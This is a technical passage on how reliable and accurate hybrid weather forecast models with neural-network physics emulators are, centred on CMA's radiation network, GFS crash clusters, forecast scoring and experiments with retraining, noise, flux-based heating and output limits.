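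The retrained model then ran in real time, once a day, for four months without an interruption. This is better evidence, because the network had not been trained on weather from those months. If the 120 or so forecasts were independent, the interruption rate is below about 2.5%. The improvement would also be very unlikely to be due to chance, since a model with a rate of 8.6% would complete 120 such forecasts without an interruption only about once in 50,000 attempts.

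Jing and colleagues do not give the dates of the four months, but the January 2026 version of their paper already mentions a daily real-time run that used the radiation network alongside two other machine-learning modules. If the four months began around then, they covered the northern winter and the southern hemisphere's cyclone season, but ended before most of the western Pacific typhoon season, which peaks from July to October.

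The retrained model has been tested on at least one severe typhoon that was not in its training data. The team ran it on past dates in January and July 2024, and those forecasts included Kaemi, the first super typhoon of that year. They report forecast scores for the two months but not how many forecasts were interrupted. If they started one forecast a day and all 62 finished, the combined total would be 182 forecasts without a failure, and the upper limit on the interruption rate would fall to 1.6%.

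### How many forecasts without a failure are enough

If each forecast has the same chance $p$ of stopping early, the chance that $n$ independent forecasts all finish is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Forecasts without a failure | Upper limit on the interruption rate | Time needed at one forecast a day |
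| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7 weeks |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |

To show that a network's failure rate is below 0.1%, a centre needs about 3,000 forecasts if none fails, 4,700 if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. The network has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it will complete 3,000 forecasts without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% if its true rate is 0.01%.

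A daily real-time run cannot supply 3,000 forecasts, because the model will change first. *GFS V16.0.0* (Yang and Manikin, 2020) lists major upgrades to the American GFS in 2016, 2017 and 2019, with another due in early 2021. Retraining a network for new model levels also means starting the count again. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates that a centre can run many at a time.

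The formula also assumes that the forecasts are independent, which daily ten-day forecasts are not. Each one shares nine of its ten days with the next, so a typhoon that appears in one will usually appear in several others. A standard correction for groups of $m$ related forecasts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same group: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the whole group always fails or finishes together. With groups of ten and $\rho = 0.3$, CMA's 120 forecasts are worth about 32 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 2.5% to 8.8%. In the extreme case of $\rho = 1$, they are worth 12, and the limit is 22%. A model that still had the original rate of 18% would then get through the four months about 9% of the time.

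### Ensembles and longer forecasts

Many centres run a single forecast and also an ensemble of about 50, each started from a slightly different state. If each member fails independently with probability $p$, all 50 finish with probability $(1-p)^{50}$.

| Interruption rate | Single forecasts lost per year, at two a day | Ensembles of 50 that finish complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 131 | 0.005% |
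| 2.5% | 18 | 28% |
| 0.4% | 3 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 99.5% |

CMA's four months of forecasts cannot rule out an interruption rate of 2.5%, which would leave nearly three in four ensembles incomplete. Even at 0.1%, a centre that runs two ensembles a day would lose about 37 members a year. Losing only one a year would require a rate of about 0.003%, and demonstrating that rate would take about 110,000 forecasts without a failure.

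Members of one ensemble share much of their weather, so real failures would be less evenly spread than in the table. For example, an average rate of 2.5% could come entirely from half the members crashing on one day in 20. Then 95% of the ensembles would be complete, and each of the others would lose about 25 members.

Losing members in severe weather also distorts the forecast when people most need it to be reliable. Suppose 20 of 50 members develop a violent typhoon, and ten of those crash because the typhoon takes the network outside its training data. The complete ensemble would have given a 40% chance of a violent typhoon, but the remaining 40 members give 25%.

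Ensembles often run for 15 days rather than ten. If the chance of stopping is the same on every day, a rate of 18% over ten days means a daily hazard of about 2%, and the rate over 15 days is

$$1 - (1 - 0.18)^{15/10} = 26\%.$$

The hazard may well change during a forecast. It could be highest in the first hours, when the model is still adjusting to a starting state that does not quite suit it, in which case extending a ten-day forecast to 15 days would add few failures. It could also rise with time as an error slowly builds up. The NeuralGCM runs by Pantiukhin and colleagues are an extreme case. They all broke down after about four months, so a ten-day test would have given an interruption rate of zero. A centre that wants 15-day forecasts should test the model over the full 15 days. If developers publish the day of each failure, others can see whether the hazard is rising.

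### Why failures come in clusters

The best-documented cluster of crashes comes from a conventional model, version 16 of the GFS. Before it went into service in March 2021, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) ran it on past dates and then in real time alongside the operational version. Zhou and Juang (2023), in *A model instability issue in the National Centers for Environmental Prediction*, list eight 16-day forecasts from these trials that crashed.

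All eight crashed as a strong tropical cyclone made landfall or approached an island. In about 200 seconds, the lowest model layer, normally about 20 metres thick, shrank almost to nothing at one grid point. The pressure there rose above 5,000 hectopascals, and an updraught of 5 metres per second turned into a downdraught of over 200. The cause was the way the dynamical core estimated winds at the boundaries between layers, and no neural network was involved.

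Six of the eight crashed forecasts involved Typhoon Haishen as it approached the island of Yakushima in southern Japan. They started between 06 UTC on 2 September and 00 UTC on 6 September 2020. NCEP runs the GFS four times a day, which makes 16 start times in that window, so more than a third of the forecasts started then crashed.

The trials covered all start dates from 10 May 2019 onwards, and the first crash was in the forecast from 22 July 2020. At four forecasts a day, that is about 1,750 in a row without a failure, including the whole 2019 typhoon season. Assuming independent forecasts, the estimated interruption rate would have been below 0.2%. CMA's four months without an interruption is a much shorter record and cannot rule out a cluster like the one in summer 2020.

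Clusters also occur outside the tropics. The Rapid Update Cycle (RUC) was a short-range American model that NCEP ran every hour. On 21 January 2010, it failed run after run from 03 UTC onwards. Manikin (2010), in *RUC failures today*, attributed the failures to a jet stream of over 100 metres per second entering the model's domain from the west. Winds that strong probably violated the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition, which limits the time step for a given wind speed and grid spacing. The backup run also failed, so a backup that uses the same model offers little protection against this kind of failure. Shortening the time step from 20 to 15 seconds solved the problem, and the 17 UTC run used the new setting.

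In an undated notice to users, NCEP described several other RUC failures, which happened when strong mountain waves formed east of the Sierra Nevada. The remedy was again a shorter time step, which delayed the products by a minute or two.

These models failed in bursts because weather systems persist. A jet stream or a typhoon can last for a week or more, and every forecast started during that time, or in the days before, has to simulate it. The chance that a forecast includes such a system also depends on the season. A network that extrapolates badly in typhoons should therefore fail mostly from July to October. One that fails in extreme cold should do so mostly around January, when the Arctic is coldest, and around July and August, when the Antarctic is coldest.

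Some forecasts of a dangerous storm will still finish without crashing. Ten of the 16 GFS forecasts from the Haishen window did, presumably because small differences in the storm's track or strength kept the lowest layer from collapsing.

### Choosing start dates

Random dates, like those Jing and colleagues chose for 2023, give an unbiased estimate of the average rate over that year. But 50 random ten-day forecasts leave about a quarter of the year's days uncovered, so they can easily miss a short-lived extreme.

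A test should also include every start time that the centre uses. Only two of the eight GFS crashes were in forecasts started at 00 UTC, so a trial with one forecast a day at that hour would have missed the other six. Using several start times per storm also makes the test more likely to catch a crash. A single forecast picked at random from the Haishen window would have crashed 38% of the time, while four picked at random would have included at least one crash 88% of the time.

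CMA trained its network on data from 2022 and retrained it using failures from 2023, so neither year can now provide an independent test. Testing on several other complete years would be better than testing on one, since the GFS trials show that a whole typhoon season can pass without trouble.

Choosing difficult dates can reduce the number of forecasts needed. Suppose a centre picks the most dangerous tenth of all start dates and runs 150 forecasts from them without a failure. The rate on those dates is then below 2%. If failures never happen on the other dates, the overall rate is below 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 forecasts from random dates to show. This reduction depends on that assumption. CMA's team attributed most, but not all, of its nine failures to extrapolation, and a list of dangerous weather based on typhoons alone would have missed the jet stream that stopped the RUC.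 A centre could therefore run some forecasts from difficult dates to find failures and others from random dates to check that it has not overlooked a cause.

The conventional model's archived forecasts are a better guide to difficult start dates than observed storms, because a forecast can develop a typhoon that never forms in reality or make a real one too strong. A developer can count the columns in each archived forecast that have values outside the range of the training data, and rank the start dates by that count. This takes far less computation than running the forecasts again. It does not find the states that only the network's own errors would produce, which is another reason to keep some random dates.

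Large tests still take a lot of computing time. According to Yang and Manikin's figures, each day of a GFS version 16 forecast takes about 7.7 minutes on 484 supercomputer nodes, so three thousand ten-day forecasts would use nearly two million node-hours. NOAA's *EMC-NCO GFS.v16 Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2020) lists a lack of computing resources as a risk, because the National Hurricane Center required three years of reforecasts. The plan was to shorten them, and the trials eventually covered about a year and a half. If the forecasts were independent, then at four a day, three years without a failure would have put the interruption rate below 0.07%, and a year and a half would have put it below 0.14%.

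Near misses provide more information from the same number of forecasts. CMA's hybrid model keeps the network's output within fixed limits, and each time a limit takes effect, the network has returned an implausible value that might otherwise have done damage. The second referee of the paper by Jing and colleagues asked how often this happens, and whether anyone would notice if the network made large errors near the edge of its training data without crashing the model. Counting these events in every forecast would address both points. If they occur in one forecast in ten, a hundred forecasts would give a reasonable estimate of their frequency and show in what weather they occur, even if all hundred finish.

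Zhou and Juang made a similar check for GFS version 16. Their temporary fix raised the minimum thickness of a layer from 2 to 6 metres, and all eight crashed forecasts then finished. As at CMA, these were the same cases that had prompted the fix. But the team also checked randomly chosen successful forecasts and found no layers thinner than 6 metres, so the limit does nothing in ordinary forecasts. Together with a known physical cause, this is a better reason to trust the fix than eight successful reruns.

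### Conventional models and other hybrid models

No centre appears to have published a regular interruption rate for its conventional forecast model, but the GFS trials allow a rough estimate. Yang and Manikin list 421 days of start dates for the reforecasts, and the real-time trial had added about 110 more by the last crash on Zhou and Juang's list. At four forecasts a day, eight crashes in about 2,100 forecasts is a rate of about 0.4%. If the reforecasts ran only once a day, the rate would be about 0.9%. These figures show how often a carefully developed conventional model may crash in its final trials. They do not describe the GFS in service, because NCEP fixed the problem before the new version became operational.

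*Failure analysis of parameter-induced simulation crashes in climate models* gives a much higher figure for CCSM4, an American climate model. When the researchers varied the settings of its ocean component, about 8.5% of the simulations crashed for numerical reasons (46 of 540 in LLNL's data set, *climate simulation crashes*). This rate is not a baseline for forecasts, because the researchers deliberately tried unusual combinations of settings, whereas a forecasting centre uses one combination that it has tested thoroughly.

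Studies of other hybrid models rarely start one network from many dates. *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties* (2024) describes networks for small-scale atmospheric processes in the climate model CESM2. In one setup, six of seven runs with a single network crashed within five days. The team also combined several networks into one scheme and started the model in January, June and October 2013. The start date affected how long a run lasted, but all the combined schemes became unstable within a month, mainly because ice built up in the lower tropical stratosphere and changed the radiation there.

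| Model | What differed between runs | Runs that stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMA with the first radiation network | Start date | 9 of 50 |
| CMA with the retrained network, real time | Start date | 0 of about 120 |
| GFS with a network for all its physics | Start date | 0 of 24 |
| GFS version 16 before the fix, conventional | Start date | 8 of about 2,100 |
| CCSM4, conventional | Ocean settings | 46 of 540 |
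| CESM2 with single networks | Network | 6 of 7, within five days |

CMA's first network was clearly less reliable than the conventional GFS, since even the lower end of its interval, 8.6%, is about 20 times the GFS rate. It is unclear whether the retrained network is also less reliable. The upper end of its interval, 2.5%, is six times the GFS rate, and lowering that limit to 0.4% would take about 750 independent forecasts without a failure. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% would require about 4,600 forecasts with each model.

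The most relevant baseline for a hybrid model is its own host model, started from the same dates. Jing and colleagues do not report whether the version with RRTMG finished the 50 forecasts of 2023. A developer can get most of this information with little computation by rerunning the host model only from the dates on which the hybrid model crashed. CMA would have needed nine extra forecasts. If the host model also crashed in any of them, something other than the network might have caused those crashes.

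## Forecast accuracy measured inside the coupled model

A centre can judge a finished forecast against the weather that followed or against the host model's own forecast from the same starting state. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026), which describes a network that reproduces an entire ocean model, argues that an emulator should be judged only against its parent model's run, because a comparison with observations mixes the emulator's errors with the parent's. A weather centre needs both comparisons, since its users care about the weather, not the parent model.

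### How centres score a forecast

The usual score for large-scale weather is the anomaly correlation of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, about 5.5 km up. An anomaly is a departure from the normal value for the place and time of year. With forecast heights $f_i$, analysed heights $a_i$ and normal heights $c_i$ at grid points $i$, each with an area weight $w_i$,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)(a_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)^2 \; \sum_i w_i (a_i - c_i)^2}}.$$

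A perfect forecast has a correlation of 1. Forecasters conventionally call a forecast useful until its correlation drops below 0.6, and the number of predictable days is how long that takes. The correlation compares only patterns, so a forecast with every high and low in the right place but at half strength would also score 1. A network that weakens highs and lows can therefore still score well.

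For rain, forecasters choose a threshold and count hits $H$ (rain forecast and observed), misses $M$ (observed only) and false alarms $F$ (forecast only). The threat score and the frequency bias are

$$\text{TS} = \frac{H}{H + M + F}, \qquad B = \frac{H + F}{H + M}.$$

If heavy rain falls at 40 stations and the model forecasts it at 50, 30 of them correctly, the threat score is 0.5 and the bias is 1.25. A forecast rain band of the right size, displaced by half its width, has a perfect bias of 1 but a threat score of 0.33.

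A lower frequency bias is an improvement only if the model was forecasting rain too often. A model with a low threat score can raise it by forecasting rain over a wider area. At a threat score of 0.2, adding a station to the forecast rain area raises the score on average if the chance of rain there is above about 17%.

Centres usually report near-surface accuracy as the mean absolute error of temperature at 2 metres and wind at 10 metres. Radiation warms the ground by day and cools it at night, so a network's errors in surface fluxes quickly affect the 2-metre temperature. They affect the wind less directly, through pressure and turbulence.

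### CMA's forecasts for January and July 2024

Jing and colleagues ran their retrained radiation network in the 12.5 km model for two past months and compared the forecasts with those of the operational system, which uses RRTMG.

| Score | January 2024 | July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 hPa height | Comparable; slightly fewer predictable days in the Northern Hemisphere | Comparable |
| Threat score | Hybrid better for light and moderate rain up to day 3 | Hybrid better for heavy and torrential rain up to day 1.5 |
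| Rain bias | Hybrid lower up to day 2, then higher | Hybrid higher for light and moderate rain, lower for heavy and torrential |
| 2 m temperature error | Comparable | Hybrid better up to day 1.5, worse after day 2 |
| 10 m wind error | Hybrid worse | Hybrid worse |

At all other lead times and rain intensities, the hybrid's rain forecasts were comparable or worse.

The table follows the developers' description, but the second referee of the paper by Jing and colleagues read some of the graphs differently. According to the referee, the hybrid's rain bias in January was lower only for light rain in the first two days, and higher everywhere else. If so, the hybrid's better threat score for moderate rain may come partly from forecasting more of it. The referee also found differences of up to 0.2 kelvin between January temperature errors that the paper calls comparable. If the operational model's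 typical error is about 2 kelvin, that is a difference of up to 10%, whereas ECMWF's move to hourly radiation reduced temperature errors by at most 3%.

Results for individual weather events were also mixed. During a cold wave on 19 and 20 January, the operational model underestimated the temperature drop over central Inner Mongolia, and the hybrid's two- and three-day forecasts showed a slightly stronger drop. For a heat wave in July, the hybrid's one-day forecast was closer to the observed extent than the operational model's, but its two- and three-day forecasts underestimated the hot area in Xinjiang even more than the operational model did.

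For Typhoon Kaemi, both models had similar errors in track and intensity, and both forecast too little heavy rain, the hybrid slightly more than the operational model. The referee pointed out that the operational rain map covers only land while the hybrid's includes the sea, so readers cannot compare them properly. Track is also a weak test of a radiation network, because the surrounding winds largely determine where a typhoon goes over a few days, and a network could get the heating inside the storm wrong without changing its track much.

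Jing and colleagues do not say whether both models started from the same analyses. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) compares the IFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model and a combination of the two. All three started from identical initial conditions, so any difference in the forecasts came from the models.

### Outperforming the scheme it copies

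The referee mainly objects to the word "outperform", and argues that because the network only copies RRTMG, any change in the forecast is emulation error, which will improve the forecast in some places and worsen it in others. On this view, the better rain scores are as much a sign of error in the network as the worse wind scores.

A little algebra supports the referee. Let $E$ be the error of the host model's forecast at some place and time, and $D$ the change that the network makes to that forecast. The hybrid's mean squared error is

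$$\overline{(E + D)^2} = \overline{E^2} + 2\,\overline{E D} + \overline{D^2}.$$

Suppose the host model's typical error in 2-metre temperature is 2 kelvin and the network typically changes the forecast by 0.5 kelvin. If the changes are uncorrelated with the host's errors, the typical error rises to 2.06 kelvin, or 3% worse. If their correlation is −0.25, the typical error falls to 1.94 kelvin, or 3% better. The emulation error is the same size in both cases, so comparing the forecasts with observations cannot measure it.

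The correlation could be negative because the host model is too cold in a region that the network happens to heat slightly too much. This improves the forecast only until the centre corrects the cold bias, after which the same network makes the region too warm. Something similar may have happened in *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance of neural network radiation*, which ran a radiation emulator with 15 cloud microphysics schemes. With schemes other than the one used in training, the forecasts were further from the control run, but their 2-metre temperature errors against observations fell by 0.9 to 5.4%.

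To fix the hybrid's worse wind and large-scale scores, Jing and colleagues propose adding satellite data or more exact radiation calculations to the training. Better training targets might improve on RRTMG, but the operational model got its better wind scores with RRTMG itself, so the hybrid would have matched them by copying RRTMG more closely.

### An emulator of a better scheme

An emulator can outperform the operational scheme if it is trained on a better one. Chantry, Hatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning emulation of gravity wave drag in numerical weather forecasting*, tested this in ECMWF's forecast model, the IFS. Fronts and storms produce gravity waves too small for the model's grid to resolve. These waves carry momentum upwards and slow or speed up the winds where they break. The operational scheme for this drag launches waves in 4 directions at 20 speeds. They trained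 neural networks on a version with 16 directions and 100 speeds, which takes about 20 times as much computation.

They then ran ten-day forecasts on a 25 km grid with the operational scheme, the detailed scheme and the networks, starting from each of the 62 days in July and December 2019, and scored them against ECMWF's analyses. The detailed scheme reduced temperature errors, by more than 0.2 kelvin over the poles at long lead times, and the networks improved the forecasts in very similar places. This match is much better evidence than a higher score alone, because the detailed scheme shows where the improvement should appear. The networks also made winds slightly worse in the tropics near 1 hectopascal.

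Networks trained in two ways had similar ten-day scores. One method gave every level equal weight, and the other gave more weight to levels with large tendencies, which are mostly near the model top. In six one-year runs per network on a 125 km grid, the equal-weight networks reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, a slow reversal of the winds high above the equator that moves downwards over many months. The others did not reproduce the descent properly, probably because the drag at about 70 hectopascals is ten times smaller than at the top and hardly affected their training. All the networks were stable in these runs.

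The networks saved no time on ordinary processors. In a ten-day forecast, one with 100,000 weights took 360 seconds per thread, compared with 300 for the operational scheme. It therefore offered the detailed scheme's accuracy for roughly the operational scheme's computing time. Before any operational use, Chantry and colleagues wanted further tests on a 9 km grid, in ensembles, in seasonal forecasts, and inside the system that produces the starting states.

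*Machine learning to emulate components of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System* (Chantry and Dueben, December 2021) reports successful data assimilation experiments with linearised versions of the gravity-wave network. ECMWF had found its early radiation emulator hard to keep up to date, but Chantry and colleagues saw no noticeable loss when they tried the gravity-wave networks in three consecutive IFS versions. In slides, Chantry (2022) called the scheme a test-bed for proof of concept and moved on to radiation, which takes up much more of the computation.

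Later, *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization* kept the IFS's radiative transfer equations and used neural networks only for the optical properties of the gases, which is slower than replacing the whole scheme but more robust. At CMA, Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, trained a neural network emulator of gravity-wave drag on a year of ten-day forecasts. After six hours, the hybrid model differed from the original by an average of 0.055 metres per second in 10-metre wind and 0.013 kelvin in 500-hectopascal temperature. The hybrid model completed a ten-day run, and the network was twice as fast as the original scheme on fewer than 8,000 processor cores.

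### Separating emulation error from chaos

It is hard to judge whether 0.013 kelvin is large without a baseline, because chaos alone makes two runs of the same model drift apart. Price-Broncucia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The ensemble consistency test* that a new compiler, new hardware or a mathematically equivalent rewrite of the code is enough to make runs diverge. Modellers have therefore mostly stopped expecting identical output and compare runs statistically instead. Zeman and Schär (2022) developed such a test in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences* for changes like a move to new hardware, and found it very sensitive.

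The same approach could settle much of the dispute about the CMA network. For each start date, the centre would run the host model with RRTMG several times, changing the initial temperatures by a tiny amount each time. The spread of these runs' scores would show how much chaos alone changes them. If the hybrid's scores fell within that spread, there would be no detectable emulation error in this test, while scores outside it would indicate a real difference, whether better or worse.

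Chaos changes individual forecasts a lot by day five or so, but in no preferred direction, so its effect on an average score shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. If a tiny perturbation typically changes one forecast's temperature error by 0.3 kelvin, the average over 31 independent January forecasts would typically vary by only $0.3/\sqrt{31} \approx 0.05$ kelvin. The 0.2 kelvin that the referee read from the graphs would be about four times that variation, so chaos would be an unlikely explanation.

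Belochitski and Krasnopolsky averaged 24 forecasts made with the GFS physics emulator and compared them with the same average from the original model. Winds in the upper troposphere differed by about 0.1 metres per second, or about 1% of their strength. When they averaged over all levels, most local differences appeared only after day 7, but a warm or cold bias at the poles was present from the first day. The emulator almost certainly causes the polar bias, because chaos has had no time to act on the first day. The later differences might be partly due to chaos, but the study lacks a second set of 24 control forecasts with tiny perturbations, which would show how much. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky also left the usual forecast scores for a later publication, and these averages don't measure how often the model with the emulator put a storm in the wrong place.

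A sensitive test will eventually detect any emulator, since no network copies its scheme exactly. A centre must therefore also decide how large a difference it will accept. One natural reference is the spread of its operational ensemble, whose initial perturbations represent uncertainty in the starting state. That uncertainty is much larger than a rounding error, and an emulator whose effect is small by comparison would do little harm to the forecast.

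### Wrong without crashing

The referee's other concern was that the network might make large errors near the edge of its training data. A forecast with such errors still counts as a success in the interruption rate if it runs to completion.

After successfully emulating ECMWF's scheme for waves from fronts and storms, Chantry and colleagues tried to emulate its scheme for waves from mountains, which is inactive over most of the globe. Most of their networks learned to return zero for almost every column. The IFS ran with the emulated scheme, but the forecast was only about as good as one with no mountain-wave scheme. Training only on places with rough terrain did not solve the problem, and leaving out some of the inactive cases often produced drag where the real scheme gives none. Giorkallos and Bovalo, who later worked on the same scheme, describe the test inside the IFS as the "real" evaluation.

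The measures that stopped CMA's interruptions may have turned some crashes into errors of this kind. When the network's output passes one of its fixed limits, the referee doubts that the limit value is the correct flux for the column. Jing and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the nine forecasts that finished only after retraining. Comparing these nine with the RRTMG forecasts from the same dates would be the most direct check available.

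Hemispheric scores would probably not reveal a large error confined to one storm. A typhoon with a radius of 500 km covers about 0.3% of a hemisphere. If the network made that whole area 3 kelvin too warm, the hemisphere's mean absolute temperature error would rise by less than 0.01 kelvin. To find such errors, a centre has to score storms, cold outbreaks and other extremes separately, and compare the hybrid with the host model as well as with observations.

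A forecasting centre can also check the network while the forecast runs, by calling the original scheme, RRTMG, on a small sample of the network's columns. For a forecast that needs 150 million radiation profiles, a 1% sample gives 1.5 million comparisons. If the network's output were badly wrong for one column in 10,000, the sample would include about 150 of those columns. RRTMG would do 1% of its former work, which is little compared with the computation the network saves. In Belochitski and Krasnopolsky's hybrid GFS, the original physics still ran alongside the network, so they could have recorded the difference for every column with hardly any extra computation.

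## Experiments on what prevents interruptions

After nine of the CMA hybrid model's first 50 forecasts were interrupted, Jing and colleagues made four changes. They retrained the network with samples from the failed forecasts, added random noise to the training inputs, computed heating rates from the predicted fluxes, and kept the network's output within fixed limits. All 50 forecasts then finished. The team mainly credits the retraining and the noise, which it treats as one remedy, but does not report an interruption rate for each change on its own.

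CMA could separate some of these effects with 18 forecasts. The limits and the flux-based heating rates need no retraining, so the team could run the original network twice from each of the nine failed dates, once with only the limits switched on and once with only the new heating rates.

Other teams have changed one thing at a time, mostly in climate models.

| Change | Host model | Other changes at the same time | Before | After |
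| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on failures, noise, flux-based heating, output limits | CMA forecast model | All four together | 9 of 50 forecasts stopped | All 50 finished |
| Noise in training | ICON with learned convection | None | Unstable after 1.5 to 3 years | 20 years |
| No negative water | ICON with learned microphysics | None | Crashed within days | Several years |
| Capped tendencies | ICON with learned microphysics | Added to the ban on negative water | Several years | 10 years |
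| Correction switched off in unfamiliar columns | Climate model with a 200 km grid | None | Crashed on day 38 | Neither of two runs crashed |

Except for the CMA row, these results are lengths of continuous runs, so they cannot be converted into interruption rates for forecasts.

### Retraining on failed cases

When a forecast stopped, the CMA team traced the failure to the point where the exchange between the network and the host model broke down. They added the extreme samples that had triggered the failures to the original data and trained the same network design again. Because these samples come from the hybrid model's own runs, they can include states that no archive contains, and RRTMG can compute the correct fluxes for them.

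Jing and colleagues call this experience replay, a term from reinforcement learning for training again on stored experience. They cite Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 used a form of it to run stable long simulations with a learned physics scheme in NCAR's Community Atmosphere Model. That version filters the samples during training to limit the build-up of errors.

*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* reports that giving extreme samples too much weight made the network predict extreme tendencies too often and destabilised the coupled model. The ICON team drew 23 million samples at random and added 2 million with unusually large positive or negative tendencies. Jing and colleagues do not report how many failed samples they added or how heavily they weighted them, so another centre would have to find a workable proportion by trial.

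CMA will also have to retrain its network whenever it changes its vertical levels. The stored failures will still be on the old levels, and the new network may fail in different places, so CMA would probably have to repeat the search for failures as well as the training.

Developers can include some extremes in the training data before anything fails. *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization* drew the training data for its gas networks from about 164,000 atmospheric profiles, including 17 chosen because they contain the collection's highest and lowest temperature, humidity and ozone at different pressures. This takes almost no computing, but it only covers extremes that occur in ordinary weather data.

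### Noise in the training inputs

Noise works on the part of the network that offline scores barely constrain, its response to small changes in the input. Suppose a developer adds random noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the inputs $x$ and leaves the target $y$ unchanged. For small noise and a network that already fits well, the average squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\eta) - y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert f(x) - y \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_f \rVert_F^2,$$

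where $\lVert J_f \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in the network's Jacobian. Training with noise therefore penalises strong responses of any kind, including the spurious ones that make errors grow.

Adding noise to the inputs also weakens correct responses. In the earlier column with two quantities, $a$ has a standard deviation of 1, $b$ has one of 0.01, and the true scheme halves both at every step. If the developer adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$ to both inputs, the best-fitting linear emulator multiplies the true response to each quantity by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the quantity's standard deviation. That factor is 0.998 for $a$ but only 0.04 for $b$, so the emulator shrinks $b$ by 2% per step instead of 50%. This is still much safer than emulator A, which made $b$ grow by 10% per step.

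A developer emulating an existing scheme can avoid this loss by perturbing the input columns, running the original scheme on them, and training the network on the output. The network then learns how RRTMG responds to a disturbance. Jing and colleagues mention adding noise but not recomputing the targets for the noisy inputs.

The best evidence for noise on its own comes from *Beyond the Training Data*. The team trained neural networks to represent convection using output from E3SM, then ran them in ICON, where the original networks failed after 1.5 to 3 years. They then continued training with noise that started at 5% of each input's standard deviation. After each pass through the data, they reduced the noise by 10% if the network's $R^2$ had fallen by more than 0.2, and otherwise increased it by 10%.

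An allowance of 0.2 is large for networks that started at about 0.89. A developer choosing networks by offline score would have rejected the noisy ones, but they ran for 20 years.

However, these failures developed slowly. The team attributes them to the move to a different climate model, where the network's small errors have a consistent sign and add up over time. The 20-year runs are therefore only indirect evidence that noise would help in a typhoon on day four.

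Noise can also be added during the run itself. Brenowitz and colleagues (2020) found that averaging the output over perturbed copies of the input let a simulation with an unstable network run longer. They do not recommend this as a general remedy, because perturbations large enough to have this effect push the inputs outside the training data.

### Heating rates from fluxes

To make the heating consistent with the fluxes, Jing and colleagues now discard the heating rates that the network predicts and compute them from its fluxes. For layer $i$, with boundary $i$ above it and boundary $i+1$ below it, the heating rate is

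$$H_i = \frac{g}{c_p}\,\frac{(D_i - U_i) - (D_{i+1} - U_{i+1})}{p_{i+1} - p_i},$$

where $D$ is the downward flux, $U$ the upward flux and $p$ the pressure at each boundary. (In their paper the two fluxes have the same sign, which gives the same result if the model stores upward fluxes as negative numbers.)

Multiplying each $H_i$ by $c_p(p_{i+1}-p_i)/g$ and adding up the layers gives the total energy that the column absorbs. All the fluxes at the boundaries between layers cancel, which leaves

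$$\sum_i \frac{c_p}{g}\,(p_{i+1}-p_i)\,H_i = (D - U)_{\text{top}} - (D - U)_{\text{surface}}.$$

If the network's flux is wrong by 1 watt per square metre at a boundary inside the column, one layer gets too much energy and its neighbour too little by the same amount, so the error adds no energy to the column as a whole. Errors in separately predicted heating rates need not cancel in this way. According to *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization*, most earlier radiation emulators predicted heating rates together with fluxes only at the top and the surface, which breaks energy conservation.

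Calculating heating rates from fluxes is less accurate in thin layers. CMA's typical flux error is about 0.01 watts per square metre. In a layer 1 hectopascal thick, an error that large at one boundary changes the heating rate by 0.08 kelvin per day, more than five times the typical error reported for the shortwave heating rates the network predicts directly. Errors at neighbouring boundaries may partly cancel, but the published figures do not show how much.

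The design of the network makes a large difference to the error in heating rates. *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization* cites a comparison for shortwave radiation in which simple networks replaced the whole scheme. Heating rates computed from their fluxes had a typical error of 1.35 kelvin per day. Recurrent networks, which pass information up and down the column from layer to layer as the physical calculation does, reduced the error to 0.16 kelvin per day.

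Nobody seems to have measured how much flux-based heating reduces crashes in a radiation emulator. Experience with convection suggests that conserving energy is not enough to prevent them. *Beyond the Training Data* added a training penalty for creating or destroying energy, water or momentum. Without the penalty, a network running in ICON had a typical energy imbalance of 26 watts per square metre. Adding the penalty and taking about a third of the output from the conventional scheme reduced the imbalance to 1 watt per square metre. Mixing in the conventional scheme alone would have left about 17 watts. However, the noise extended the runs to 20 years, not the penalty.

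### Limits at run time

The ICON microphysics team tested limits step by step. The host model applies each rate of change from their network over one time step $\Delta t$. If a cell contains 1 milligram of cloud water per kilogram of air and the network removes 1.2 milligrams, the cell ends up with less than nothing. The team's rule is

$$m_q + \Delta t\,\Delta m_q \ge 0,$$

where $m_q$ is the amount of water of type $q$ and $\Delta m_q$ its predicted rate of change.

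Before training, the team removed samples that broke this rule, but a network trained on clean data can still return slightly negative amounts. The model crashed within days without the rule at run time, but ran for several years with it.

To complete the full ten-year run, the team also had to cap the tendencies at the range found in the training data for similar states. They never tested the caps without the ban on negative water, so the caps' separate effect is unknown. The constraint layers also add computation in every cell, which is one of several reasons the learned microphysics is 155 times slower than the classical scheme.

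In a typical step, the limits acted on less than 0.1% of grid points, which on an 80 km grid is fewer than about 80 points in each model layer. Without the ban on negative water, a few such points were enough to crash the model.

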